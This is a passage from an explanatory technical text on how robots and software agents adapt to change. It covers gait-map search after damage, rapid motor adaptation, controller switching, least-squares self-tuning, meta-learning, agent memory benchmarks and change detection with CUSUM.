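Setting the derivative, −1/K² + c, to zero gives K = 1/√c, so the best number of roads halves when each check takes four times as long. If c is 0.01, the driver should have 10 roads to choose from, for a total loss of 0.2 hours. If c is 0.04, the best number is 5, for a total loss of 0.4 hours.

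The result changes if each check also gives information about other roads. If every check ruled out half of the remaining candidates, searching K roads would take only log₂K checks, or c·log₂K in total, and the best K would be about 0.69/c, which is 69 roads at c = 0.01 and 17 at c = 0.04. A system can use a very large repertoire if its tests are informative enough.

### Searching 13,000 gaits after an injury

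In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) built such a system for a six-legged robot with 18 motors. Earlier robots usually recovered from damage by diagnosing the fault and then selecting a contingency plan that engineers had prepared for it. This robot detected only that it was walking worse, then searched for a gait that still worked without diagnosing the fault.

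Before deployment, a computer built a map of possible gaits in simulation. Thirty-six numbers defined each gait, far too many for a damaged robot to search by trial and error. The researchers therefore sorted gaits by six numbers, the fraction of time that each leg spent on the ground. Each fraction could take five values, which gave the map 15,625 cells. The computer repeatedly picked a stored gait at random, altered it slightly and simulated the result. If the new gait was the fastest yet in its cell, it replaced the old one. After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map held roughly 13,000 gaits with their simulated speeds.

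A damaged robot can't trust those speeds, because the simulation assumed six working legs. It therefore treats each one as a first guess and corrects it after every trial, using a statistical model called a Gaussian process. After one trial, if we ignore measurement noise, the corrected prediction for any other gait is

simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed of the tested gait − its simulated speed)

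where similarity runs from 1 for gaits that use the legs in the same way to 0 for very different ones. With several trials, the model combines the corrections.

Suppose the map predicts speeds of 0.32 m/s for gait A, 0.31 for a very similar gait B and 0.28 for a very different gait C. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.05 m/s, 0.27 below the prediction. If B has a similarity of 0.9 to A and C has a similarity of 0.1, B's predicted speed falls to about 0.07 m/s and C's only to about 0.25. The robot therefore skips B and tries C next.

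To choose the next gait to test, the robot adds an uncertainty bonus to each gait's predicted speed and picks the highest total. The bonus is largest for gaits unlike any it has tested. This method, Bayesian optimization, keeps the robot from settling too early on one family of gaits. The search ends when a tested gait's speed exceeds 90% of the highest speed predicted for any gait in the map. In the example, if C reached 0.24 m/s, no other gait would have a higher predicted speed, so the robot would stop.

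Cully and colleagues tested six conditions, each with eight separately built maps and five runs per map, for 240 experiments. They compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. The speeds for the selected gaits are medians.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Selected gait (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
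| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and 8 trials. The slowest 5% of runs took more than 134 seconds. In a second experiment, a robot arm with eight joints, some of them stuck or misaligned, had to drop a ball into a bin. It recovered from all 14 kinds of damage, usually in under 30 seconds and fewer than 10 trials.

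The hand-designed gait couldn't compensate for damage, so beating it by a factor of three to seven isn't very impressive in itself. A more informative result is that the damaged robot kept between about half and three quarters of its undamaged speed. The map was also essential, because in simulated tests ordinary Bayesian optimization over the 36 gait parameters didn't find a working gait without it.

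The map was organised by behaviour rather than type of damage, so its gaits covered injuries that nobody had planned for. A gait that hardly uses the middle left leg is useful whether that leg is short, unpowered or missing. The robot is responsive unless it keeps its corrected predictions for the next mission.

Later researchers tried to remove the trials. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (Verma, Nair and colleagues, 2019) describes two successors to Cully and colleagues' method. One chose each action by planning ahead with a learned model of the damaged robot, so nobody had to return the robot to a starting position between trials. The other stored many neural-network policies in the map.

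Verma and colleagues returned to diagnosis. Their robot's computer simulates a healthy copy of the robot, and a network classifies the damage from how the real and simulated sensor readings differ over a single trial. A walking policy then receives the diagnosis as an extra input. This avoids a long search, but the designers have to list the kinds of damage, and the network cannot classify anything outside that list. With two kinds of damage per leg and at most two damaged legs, a six-legged robot has 73 possible states.

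### Selecting from a continuous family

A repertoire can be a continuous range of responses instead of a list. In the running example, a system that estimates a could set k equal to the estimate, which gives it a different controller for every possible condition. In rapid motor adaptation, the method Kumar and colleagues used for their four-legged robot, the policy takes eight extra numbers as input, and each setting of those numbers produces a different way of walking.

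Training has two phases, both in simulation. In the first, a network takes in 17 values that describe the true conditions, including friction, payload and the strength of each motor, and outputs the eight numbers that the policy receives. This network and the policy learn together by trial and error, so the eight numbers come to represent the aspects of the conditions that matter for walking. A real robot doesn't have access to the 17 values, so in the second phase another network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last 50 states and actions. This is possible because the same command moves a leg differently under a heavy load or on a slippery floor.

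The estimator trains on walks that it controls itself, including bad ones, because good walks alone would not include the stumbles that its own mistakes cause. On the robot, the policy acts 100 times a second while the estimate updates only about 10 times a second, which a small onboard computer can manage.

Kumar and colleagues compared several rules in simulation, under conditions that changed about once a second on average and went slightly beyond the training ranges. A fixed rule trained with domain randomization succeeded in 62.4% of runs. Rapid motor adaptation succeeded in 73.5%, and a policy that received the true eight numbers in 76.2%. Estimating the condition therefore gave about four fifths of the improvement that came from knowing it exactly.

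A version that estimated the 17 physical values succeeded in only 56.5% of runs, fewer than the fixed rule did. Some combinations of conditions are hard to distinguish by observing the robot's movements, and the robot often doesn't need to distinguish them because they call for the same way of walking. The eight numbers therefore only have to contain enough information to select the right response.

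The real robot carried loads of up to its own weight, 12 kg, with a high success rate. Without the estimator, it rarely fell but stopped moving forward once the load exceeded 8 kg. With the estimator and with plastic wrapped around its feet, it also crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In one such run, two of the eight numbers changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed while the floor remained slippery, even after its gait had recovered. The indoor comparisons used at most five trials per task, so the simulated results are stronger evidence.

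Researchers have since extended the method to two-legged robots, robot arms and hands that rotate objects, according to *DexFormer* (2026). DexFormer drops the separate estimator and trains one network on a history of movements from many randomly generated hand shapes, so designers no longer choose what the network should estimate.

Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, kept the estimator and applied it to changes in the robot's body. Their network identifies a restricted joint or an added load within 0.4 seconds. A real four-legged robot walked with one leg fully locked and, in another test, with a 5 kg load, while policies without the estimator failed. One version estimates physical quantities directly, such as each joint's range of motion, the approach that did badly in Kumar and colleagues' tests. Perhaps a locked joint is easier to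 identify from joint sensors than friction.

A practical disadvantage of rapid motor adaptation is that engineers have to train each policy together with its estimator. *TAM* (Son, Shkurti and colleagues, 2026) moves the adjustment to the motors. Its module uses a robot arm's response to recent commands to correct the torque at each joint, so that the real arm moves as an ideal one would. The same module works with policies that were trained without it. In a box-pushing task, the arm succeeded in 76.2% of trials with the module, 52.4% with rapid motor adaptation and 47.6% with no adjustment. Each method had only 21 trials, so rapid motor adaptation beat no adjustment by a single trial. It might do better on tasks with larger changes in conditions.

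### When selection goes wrong

A wrong diagnosis can be worse than no diagnosis. Suppose a lies between 1 and 2. A fixed controller at k = 1.5 keeps the lasting error at 2 or less. A pair of controllers at k = 1.25 and k = 1.75 lowers this limit to 1.33 if the system always picks the right one. But if a is 1 and the system picks 1.75, the lasting error is 4. For a car whose a is always 1, the pair gives a lower average error than the fixed controller only if the system chooses wrongly on fewer than a quarter of trips.

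The robots show the same effect. With its estimator removed, Kumar and colleagues' policy succeeded in 52.1% of simulated runs, ten percentage points below the rule that never had one. Son and colleagues also tested a policy that flips a cube. It succeeded in 50% of real trials with no adjustment, 34% when a conventional method estimated the arm's physical properties during the task and corrected for them, and 72% with their own module.

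A correct diagnosis can also go out of date. Verma and colleagues' robot runs a new diagnosis only when its reward drops below a threshold, and otherwise keeps the previous one. It would therefore miss new damage that reduces the reward only a little.

Another kind of failure occurs when no stored response fits. If a is 5, the best of the four original controllers is k = 3.5, which still multiplies the error by 1.5 at every step. A system that always picks the best-fitting model will keep using this controller, so it needs a separate test of whether that model fits well enough. For any a that the controller at 3.5 was meant to cover, its model's predictions should be off by at most 0.5·|y| + 1. When a is 5, they are off by at least 1.5·|y| − 1, so the test is certain to detect the mismatch once the error exceeds 2. The system could then stop or hand over to a safety fallback.

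Continuous families of responses also have limits. Son and colleagues' module can't compensate for a load that requires more torque than the motors can produce. Kumar and colleagues' robot, which has no camera, sometimes fell after a sudden drop on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) argues that estimators of this kind struggle under severe disturbances because they learn correlations between past movements and conditions without learning to predict what the robot will do next. The paper proposes a competing method, so its criticism needs independent tests.

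The last problem is rapid switching back and forth, which can make a system unstable even if every controller is stable. This can't happen in the running example as long as every controller in use has a mismatch below 1, because each step then shrinks the old error whatever the order. It can happen with two errors, such as a car's position p and heading h. Suppose that controller A makes the next p equal to 2h and the next h equal to 0, while controller B makes the next p equal to 0 and the next h equal to 2p. Starting from p = 1 and h = 1, the errors develop as follows:

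| Step | A only (p, h) | B only (p, h) | Alternating A and B (p, h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 8, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 16 |

Either controller alone removes both errors in two steps. When the system alternates between them, the remaining error doubles at every step, because each controller enlarges one error before removing it, and the system always switches before the removal.

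One remedy is a minimum dwell time, which is a period that the system must wait after each switch. In this example, a dwell time of two steps is enough. More generally, suppose that n steps after a switch, the error is at most C·rⁿ times its size at the switch, where r is below 1 and C allows for a temporary rise. The error shrinks from each switch to the next if the system waits for τ steps, where

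C·r^τ < 1, or τ > ln C / ln(1/r)

With C = 4 and r = 0.8, the system has to wait seven steps.

Hysteresis addresses a common cause of rapid switching, a measurement that wavers around a boundary. The system might switch up when its estimate of a rises to 1.1 and down when it falls to 0.9, instead of switching whenever the estimate crosses 1. An estimate that wobbles between 0.95 and 1.05 then causes no switching. In multiple-model switching, the equivalent is to switch only when another model fits better by some margin. However, each controller stays in use slightly beyond its ideal interval. With these thresholds and exact measurements, the designers again need five controllers instead of four to keep the error at 2.

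Dwell times have a more serious drawback, because they also hold the wrong controller in place. If a is 3.1 and the system has just selected k = 0.5, a wait of seven steps multiplies the error by about 800. Designers can let the system switch early when the error exceeds a limit, but if it switches early often, the rapid switching returns.

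## How does a system learn from one task to the next?

None of the four stored controllers worked when a = 5. A system that learns can work out a suitable k from its own measurements and keep it for the next task. The oldest methods for doing this come from control engineering, and the running example is small enough to show how they work.

### Estimating a from a single step

The error evolves as y(t+1) = a·y(t) + u(t) + w(t). The system knows its own correction u and measures the error before and after each step. It can therefore subtract the correction from the new error and divide by the old one:

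(y(t+1) − u(t))/y(t) = a + w(t)/y(t)

Without disturbances, the right-hand side is exactly a, so the system can learn a in one step. Suppose a is 3.1 and the system starts with k = 0.5 and an error of 1. The correction is −0.5 and the error grows to 2.6, so the estimate is (2.6 + 0.5)/1 = 3.1. The system sets k to 3.1, and its next correction removes the error. The same calculation works for a = 5 or any other value.

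A disturbance w makes the estimate wrong by w/y. A gust of 0.8 makes it wrong by 0.08 if the car was 10 units off centre, by 0.8 if it was 1 unit off, and by 8 if it was 0.1 off. As with the choice among stored models, a small deviation from centre gives little information.

### Combining many noisy steps

A simple average would give the useless estimates as much weight as the good ones. Least squares instead chooses the value â whose predictions would have missed by the least overall:

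minimise over â the sum, over past steps s, of (y(s+1) − u(s) − â·y(s))²

The solution is a weighted average of the one-step estimates, with weights y(s)². The system doesn't need to store its whole history to compute this. Recursive least squares keeps only the current estimate â and the total weight S, and updates both after every step:

S ← S + y(t)²

â ← â + (y(t)/S)·(y(t+1) − u(t) − â·y(t))

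The last bracket is the amount by which the latest prediction missed. As S grows, each miss moves the estimate less.

In a run with a = 3.1, the system starts with k = 0.5 and no earlier data, then sets k to its latest combined estimate before each later step.

| Step | Error before the step | Disturbance | Estimate from this step alone | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
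| 2 | 3.40 | −0.6 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| 3 | −3.32 | 0.5 | 2.95 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.9 | 8.33 | 2.98 |

The fourth step gives an absurd estimate, but the error was so small at the time that the combined value hardly moves.

Once the control works well, the error consists mostly of the latest disturbance, and the system learns slowly. If the disturbances are random with variance σ², S grows by about σ² per step, and the typical mistake in â after n steps is about 1/√n, or 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

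The mistakes that come from not knowing a add about σ²/n to the squared error at step n, and about σ²·ln n in total over n steps. This agrees with a theorem by Guo that *Control and Identification in Least-Squares Self-Tuning Regulation with Unknown Input Gain* (Liu, 2026) builds on. Over 1,000 steps the total is about 7σ², plus the extra error from the first few steps, when the estimate is still poor. A fixed rule whose k is wrong by 0.5 would add about 333σ² over the same period. Learning therefore adds very little error in the long run, as long as a stays the same.

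### Acting as if the estimate were true

Setting k equal to â treats the estimate as the true value, an approach engineers call certainty equivalence. The designer works out the best controller for known parameters and then substitutes estimates for them. In the run above, the system used its first estimate, 3.9, as if it were exact, although it came from a single gusty step. The resulting overshoot turned an error of 3.4 into one of −3.32.

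Certainty equivalence is simple to apply but hard to analyse, because the actions affect the data, the data affect the estimate, and the estimate affects the next action. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), this loop is strongly nonlinear, and much of the field has dealt with it by proving stability first, then trying to estimate the parameters, and optimising last. Hijab (2019), in *The Adaptive LQ Regulator*, calls it "fortuitous" when the method is optimal or stable, and identifies a class of linear systems for which this happens.

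The method also never acts just to learn something. This matters when the system doesn't know how strongly its corrections work, so that the error follows

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + w(t)

with both a and b unknown. The controller now has to divide by its estimate of b, and an estimate near zero produces an enormous correction. Liu proves that, for a broad class of linear systems, plain least squares still ends up controlling as well on average as if the parameters were known, provided that the estimate of b never equals zero exactly.

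However, the controller only needs the ratio a/b to hold the error at zero, and its estimate of that ratio improves quickly. Its separate estimates of a and b improve extremely slowly. Liu's formulas imply that, after a billion steps, the estimate of b would typically still be off by about 20%. This error does no harm until the task changes. If the car now has to drive one metre to the left of the centre, the controller needs b itself, but it has learned little about b from its long time in the centre. It learns b much faster when given a steady non-zero target.

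Liu also gives an extreme case in which a is zero and only b is unknown. The best way to hold the error at zero is then to do nothing, so the system never learns what its actions do. Some controllers avoid this problem by adding small test inputs, which reduce accuracy somewhat at first but provide better information later.

### Where a system keeps what it has learned

To be adaptive, the controller above has to save â at the end of a trip and set how much weight to give it on the next one. If it keeps the full S from a long trip, new measurements will barely change the estimate, but if it resets S to zero, the first gust can overwrite the saved estimate. When the saved estimate is accurate and a typically changes by τ between trips, a sensible starting value for S is σ²/τ². With gusts of about 0.5 and changes of about 0.1, that is 25, so the saved estimate gets the same weight as 25 steps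 with an error of 1.

The same choice arises in larger systems, which can keep information in three places. One is a model of the environment, and â is the smallest possible example. He and Xu describe robots that recovered from damage or changes in terrain by updating a model of their own dynamics as they worked. A model is particularly useful when the goal changes but the dynamics don't, because the system can use the same model to plan for the new goal.

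A system can also store what it learns in the weights of its neural network by training further on new data. Engineers do this when they retrain a walking robot on half an hour of real walking. Weights can hold skills that nobody knows how to write down as a model. But different skills share the same weights, so new training can overwrite old abilities, and experience with one task can interfere with another. He and Xu report simulated robot-arm tasks in which researchers reused part of a network from an earlier task and also redesigned the rewards. The benefit depended on the order of the tasks, and when the arm had to pick and place objects around an obstacle, the reused network succeeded less often on average than one trained from scratch.

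The third place is a memory that the network reads as input while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context adaptation. The memory can be a list of recent sensor readings, the internal state of a recurrent network or a text file.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test for software agents, describes all these cases with one equation:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the system stores outside the weights, e for its latest experience, and U for the procedure that updates θ and s. In recursive least squares, s is the pair â and S, and U is the two-line update above.

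### Training a system to learn quickly

In meta-learning, designers use training to improve how fast a system will learn later. They gather many related tasks, let the system learn a little on each, and adjust its starting point so that it performs better after that learning. In model-agnostic meta-learning, the starting point is a set of weights θ, and the aim is to

minimise over θ the average, over tasks i, of Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

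where Lᵢ is the loss on task i and the expression in brackets gives the weights after one ordinary training step of size α. Domain randomization, by contrast, optimises the average of Lᵢ(θ), the loss before any further learning.

These two aims can lead to different starting points. Suppose that task A needs k = 1, task B needs k = 3, and one training step moves k all the way to the value A needs but only a quarter of the way to the value B needs. A fixed rule should use the compromise, k = 2. A system that will get one training step should start at k = 3, because that step will take it to k = 1 if it faces task A. Until it takes that step, it will do worse on A than the fixed rule.

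Meta-learning can also leave the weights fixed after training and rely on memory, as RL² does. A later method, algorithm distillation, trains a network on complete records of another system's learning, including its early failures. The network can then improve on tasks it hasn't seen, according to He and Xu.

OpenAI's Rubik's-cube hand was an early physical example. Its network had a memory and trained on simulated hands and cubes that varied so much that no single way of moving suited them all. OpenAI concluded that the network had learned to infer the properties of its hand and cube during an attempt, and called this emergent meta-learning.

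All these methods need training tasks that cover the kinds of change the system will meet later. He and Xu note that methods tested on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, generalised poorly beyond narrow families of tasks. With meta-learning, designers therefore have to guess less about how the system should respond and more about which tasks to train it on.

### A walking controller that remembers its falls

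LocoFormer, which Liu and colleagues at the robotics company Skild AI published in September 2025, applies this idea to a very wide set of tasks. It is a single controller for many different robots and receives no description of the body it controls.

A program generated about 100,000 simulated robots for training. They had two or four legs, with or without wheels, and the program varied their joints, proportions, masses and motor properties. None was a copy of a commercial robot. Since the robots had different numbers of motors, the network produced commands for a large shared set of joints, and each robot used only the commands for the joints it had.

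In each training episode, LocoFormer had a random amount of practice time, during which it could fall and restart repeatedly, followed by a final attempt. The training objective counted the reward from all the attempts, so the network could increase its reward by using information from an early fall. Earlier walking controllers typically used a few hundred milliseconds of history. LocoFormer processes its history in blocks and stores its internal results for the previous block. With six layers and blocks of 128 steps, information can carry forward up to 896 steps, or about 18 seconds.

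Liu and colleagues tested it on simulated versions of ten real robots that it hadn't trained on. Each robot ran in 1,000 environments with rough ground and varied physical properties. The score, from 0 to 1, is how far the robot got towards a random goal.

| Controller | Average over ten robots | TRON1 (two legs, no ankles) |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, at once | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
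| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Network given the robot's body plan, with a short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Separate network trained on each robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Most of LocoFormer's ability to handle new bodies is already visible in the first row, where it has to identify the robot while walking. Five seconds of practice add only 0.02 on average, though this closes most of the remaining gap to the specialist networks. Practice helps much more with TRON1, because without it the robot falls before the network has had time to identify it.

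The other two general controllers did much worse, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a long memory. The recurrent network had a different architecture, and the network given the body plan differed in both its input and its memory, which covered 64 steps. A more direct test doubled the range of physical variation and measured how long generated robots stayed upright. All four body types stayed upright longer when the controller had more practice time.

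The network also seems to identify which body it is controlling. Liu and colleagues recorded its internal activity on four humanoid robots. The activity was similar across the robots in the first second, but by five seconds it had separated into a distinct cluster for each one. This resembles Alver and Precup's result with the two levers.

The researchers used software to lock one knee of a real four-legged robot as it walked. The robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on the other three legs after two to three seconds. Training had included no three-legged robots. In another demonstration, they cut off the lower legs, and the robot stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it began moving forwards with large swings of the thigh. Both recoveries happened within one attempt, so they are responsive.

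The robot in the repeated-fall demonstration used an adaptive strategy. It had to balance on two legs with no ankle motors, and it fell on the first attempt before it could adjust. The researchers kept the record of the fall in the network's memory, and by the third attempt the robot walked steadily and withstood pushes and added weight.

Liu and colleagues give no success counts for these demonstrations, so we don't know how often the robot recovered. They also don't report the obvious comparison, three attempts with the memory wiped after each fall, so we can't rule out that the third attempt went better partly because the robot happened to start in an easier position. Because the memory covers 18 seconds, the demonstrations can't show whether a robot would benefit from falls from the previous day.

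Skild AI has a commercial interest in the result, and repeating it would be expensive because the training took about 500 times as much computation as training a controller for one robot. Lack of replication is common in the field. He and Xu graded one central claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning and found none that had been independently replicated, by their definition.

### Software agents that keep notes

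An agent built on a language model reads text, such as its instructions and the results of its last action, and writes what to do next. Its developers usually leave its weights fixed between tasks, so what it learns must be saved for the next task as text or files, such as a full record of earlier work, a page of notes or a "skill" (a saved procedure or program). Developers can also train the weights on the agent's own records.

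A good score on a series of tasks doesn't prove that an agent learned from the earlier ones, since a stronger model would score higher without remembering anything. *Continual Learning Exam* contains 120 series of five professional assignments, in which later assignments build on earlier ones. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in its Claude Code program, passed 47.7% of the assignments. The main comparison is between agents that get one try per assignment and agents that get feedback and a second try, so it measures the value of feedback rather than memory.

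Researchers have to run the same agent with and without memory to measure how much memory helps. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agents that could consult memories from 100 training tasks solved 47 to 49 out of 50 new tasks, compared with 39 for an agent without memory. One method of discarding less useful memories did at least as well as keeping everything, with half the storage. But the new tasks were the same kind as the training tasks, which is the easiest case for memory.

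In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) changed the conditions during the series. In one of six domains, an agent answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with abbreviated column names and other oddities, such as prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent could run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and correct answers scored higher when it used fewer. After question 20, the researchers added a new price column while leaving the old one in place, renamed a table and split some dates into separate columns.

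Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.55 per question when it kept its history and 0.21 when it started fresh each time. These averages cover all 40 questions, so they don't show how much the history helped after the change. Asawa and colleagues report that agents often kept wrong early beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

To compare domains, they calculated how much of the possible improvement each agent achieved:

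gain = (score with history − score without history)/(maximum score − score without history)

The best agent, Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in its input, gained 25.4% on average. When the same model kept notes instead, it gained 18.2%. The most expensive memory system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, gained 8.6%, while the same model with its full history gained 20.1%.

Notes could even make performance worse. In 120 hands of poker against opponents whose style changed several times, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) without history, 340 with its full history and 115 with notes. Perhaps the notes kept conclusions about an opponent but left out the evidence that would have shown when those conclusions no longer applied.

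An agent with a full history can still overreact to its latest result. In a sales-forecasting task, one agent decided after feedback that it had overestimated demand in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 bed frames a year. One round later, it decided that this was too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. The underlying growth rates never changed, and the agent had years of data from which to estimate them. Recursive least squares avoids this overreaction by giving each new forecast error less weight as evidence accumulates.

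Asawa and colleagues also separated the gain on the first problem after each change from the gain on later problems, when the agent had already seen the new conditions. For some agents, including GPT-5.4 with its full history, almost none of the total gain came from those first problems. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because there were few such problems and they could contribute little to the total.

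More recent models show a similar pattern on research tasks. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave agents series of three to five machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. The problems in a series shared some structure, but an agent couldn't just resubmit its last solution. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from one problem to the next, while another started afresh each time. The table shows how much higher the copy that kept them scored, in points out of 100. "Over the whole period" averages the best score so far across the 30 minutes, so it is higher when an agent finds good solutions early.

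| Agent | Final score without history | Change in first solution | Change over the whole period | Change in final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |

Experience made the agents faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better results. On average, the agents with a history led their fresh copies by 24 points after a quarter of the time and by 1.2 points at the end. They gained mostly by producing a working solution sooner, by about nine minutes for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6. Once Qin and colleagues allowed for the time and quality of the first solution, no agent with a history improved faster than its fresh copy. The two agents with the best scores from a fresh start gained least in their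 final results, possibly because they had less left to learn.

Most of these comparisons rest on one pair of runs. When the researchers repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6-Sol, its gain over the whole period varied by up to 7.1 points, which is more than the average gain for either GPT model. The large gains for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are more convincing.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of the memory mattered. In a series of energy-forecasting problems, every agent started afresh but received notes from earlier problems in the series, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. Compared with unrelated notes, relevant notes improved the first solution by 2.6 to 5.9 points for three of the four agents, but those three then did worse over the whole period. The fourth, Sonnet 4.6, showed the opposite pattern. Relevant notes didn't reliably improve any agent's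 final result, and in some runs very specific notes kept Sonnet 4.6 working on a weaker type of model.

General habits may transfer better than specific solutions. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) gave coding agents memories from other kinds of programming work and examined the problems they could solve only with that help. Most of the gains came from working practices, such as making small changes and writing tests when none were available, while specific algorithms accounted for 5.5%. A language model sorted the cases into categories, so the exact percentage is less certain than the overall pattern.

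Another advantage of written memory is that other systems can read it. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra wrote notes while it learned to control simulated robots, and the notes improved other models' performance without any change to their weights. But only what GPT-6-Astra had written down transferred. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash sometimes closed the gripper only to the measured width of an object, which isn't tight enough to lift it, and the notes didn't include the fact that the gripper has to squeeze the object.

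Even a correct note doesn't guarantee a correct action. A pilot study in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that agents given the right fact failed to act on it in 45–53% of cases. In the running example, the estimate directly determines the correction, so the controller applies what it has learned automatically. A language model has to recognize that a note applies to its current task, and these results suggest that it often doesn't.

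## How long does adaptation take, and when is it worth the delay?

Adaptation time is the total time a system takes to detect a change, identify it, choose a response, put the response into effect and let the remaining error die away. In the earlier example with a = 3.1, the car with four stored controllers switched from k = 0.5 to k = 3.5 after one step, when its error had grown from 1 to 2.6. Settling took two more steps, in which the error shrank to 1.04 and then 0.42.

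Jensen and colleagues are right that an invariant system saves time, because it only has to settle. But other systems can skip steps too. The robot dog in RMA needs no separate step to detect a change, because its estimator runs continuously. Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot detects that it is walking worse but never identifies the damage.

*Resilient robot teams* (Bossens, Ramchurn and Tarapore, 2022) describes similar differences among teams of robots. Some teams diagnose a known fault and apply the matching repair, so deciding takes almost no time. If the fault is unfamiliar, a human operator may have to supply the repair, which takes as long as the operator needs. Other teams detect only that something has changed, then spend their time trying out policies.

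Robots in a team can also detect faults in one another. If one robot starts moving differently and its neighbours don't, the robot itself is probably faulty. However, Bossens and colleagues point out that a healthy robot on a slippery patch of floor would look faulty too. The comparison helps the robots notice a problem but can mislead them about its cause.

### Late detection and false alarms

A strange measurement can come from a real change or from a gust of wind. A system that reacts to every strange measurement will keep abandoning a good response, while one that waits until it is certain will react late. The standard way to manage this trade-off is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The test keeps a score g and updates it after every measurement x:

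g ← max(0, g + ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)))

Here p₀(x) is the probability density of the measurement if nothing has changed, and p₁(x) is its density after the change that the designers want to detect. The system raises an alarm when g reaches a threshold h.

Suppose the system's latest prediction error, x, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises from 0 to 1 when the change occurs. The logarithm then equals x − 0.5. Before the change, g loses 0.5 per step on average and stays near zero. Afterwards it gains 0.5 per step on average, so it takes about 2h steps to reach the threshold.

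A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the real one. If the designers want an average of at least γ steps between false alarms, they can set h = ln γ, which gives

average delay ≈ ln γ / D

where D is the average gain in g per step after the change, here 0.5. (Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, no other test can do much better in the worst case.

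The formula gives a delay of about 14 steps with one false alarm per 1,000 steps, and 28 steps with one per million. The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare, and a closer approximation gives 10 and 24 steps. A robot that checks ten times a second could therefore reduce false alarms from one every 100 seconds to one every 28 hours by waiting about 1.4 seconds longer. Small changes take much longer to detect. D depends on the square of the shift in the average, so by the formula, halving the shift makes the delay about four times as long.

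This sounds bad for systems that face small changes, but small changes also do less harm. In the running example, suppose k matched the old value of a exactly, and a then changes by d, with d between −1 and 1. The disturbances follow a bell curve with variance σ². The average squared error rises from σ² to σ²/(1 − d²), so each step of delay costs an extra

σ²·d²/(1 − d²)

The prediction now misses by d·y(t) + w(t) instead of w(t), which gives D = d²/(2(1 − d²)). Multiplying the cost per step by the delay, ln γ/D, gives a total of

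2σ²·ln γ

and d has cancelled out. With one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the total is about 14σ² for any change in this range. A change of 0.5 takes about 41 steps to detect and costs 0.33σ² per step, while a change of 0.1 takes about 1,370 steps and costs 0.01σ² per step.

The result depends on the harmful error also being the evidence the system uses to adapt. But ice on a straight road hardly affects a car's position in its lane, so the car gets almost no evidence of the ice until it brakes, when the harm may be very large.

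### How long real systems take

The systems in earlier sections adapt at very different speeds. Waymo's fleet is a slower example. In February 2024, Waymo reported that two of its driverless cars had hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. It began installing corrected software on its fleet on 20 December and finished on 12 January, 32 days after the collisions.

| System and change | Time | What the time covers | Preparation before deployment |
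|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' four-legged robot, restricted joint or added load | up to 0.4 seconds | Identifying the change | Training a policy and an estimator in simulation |
| LocoFormer, locked knee | 2–3 seconds | From the change to walking again | Training on about 100,000 simulated robots |
| Cully and colleagues' six-legged robot, damaged legs | 66 seconds (median) | Searching for a new gait | Simulating 40 million gaits over two weeks |
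| Walking robot that engineers retrain on real data | about 30 minutes | Collecting the data | Training the original controller |
| Waymo's fleet, unusual towed vehicle | 32 days | From the collisions to the last updated car | Developing the original software |

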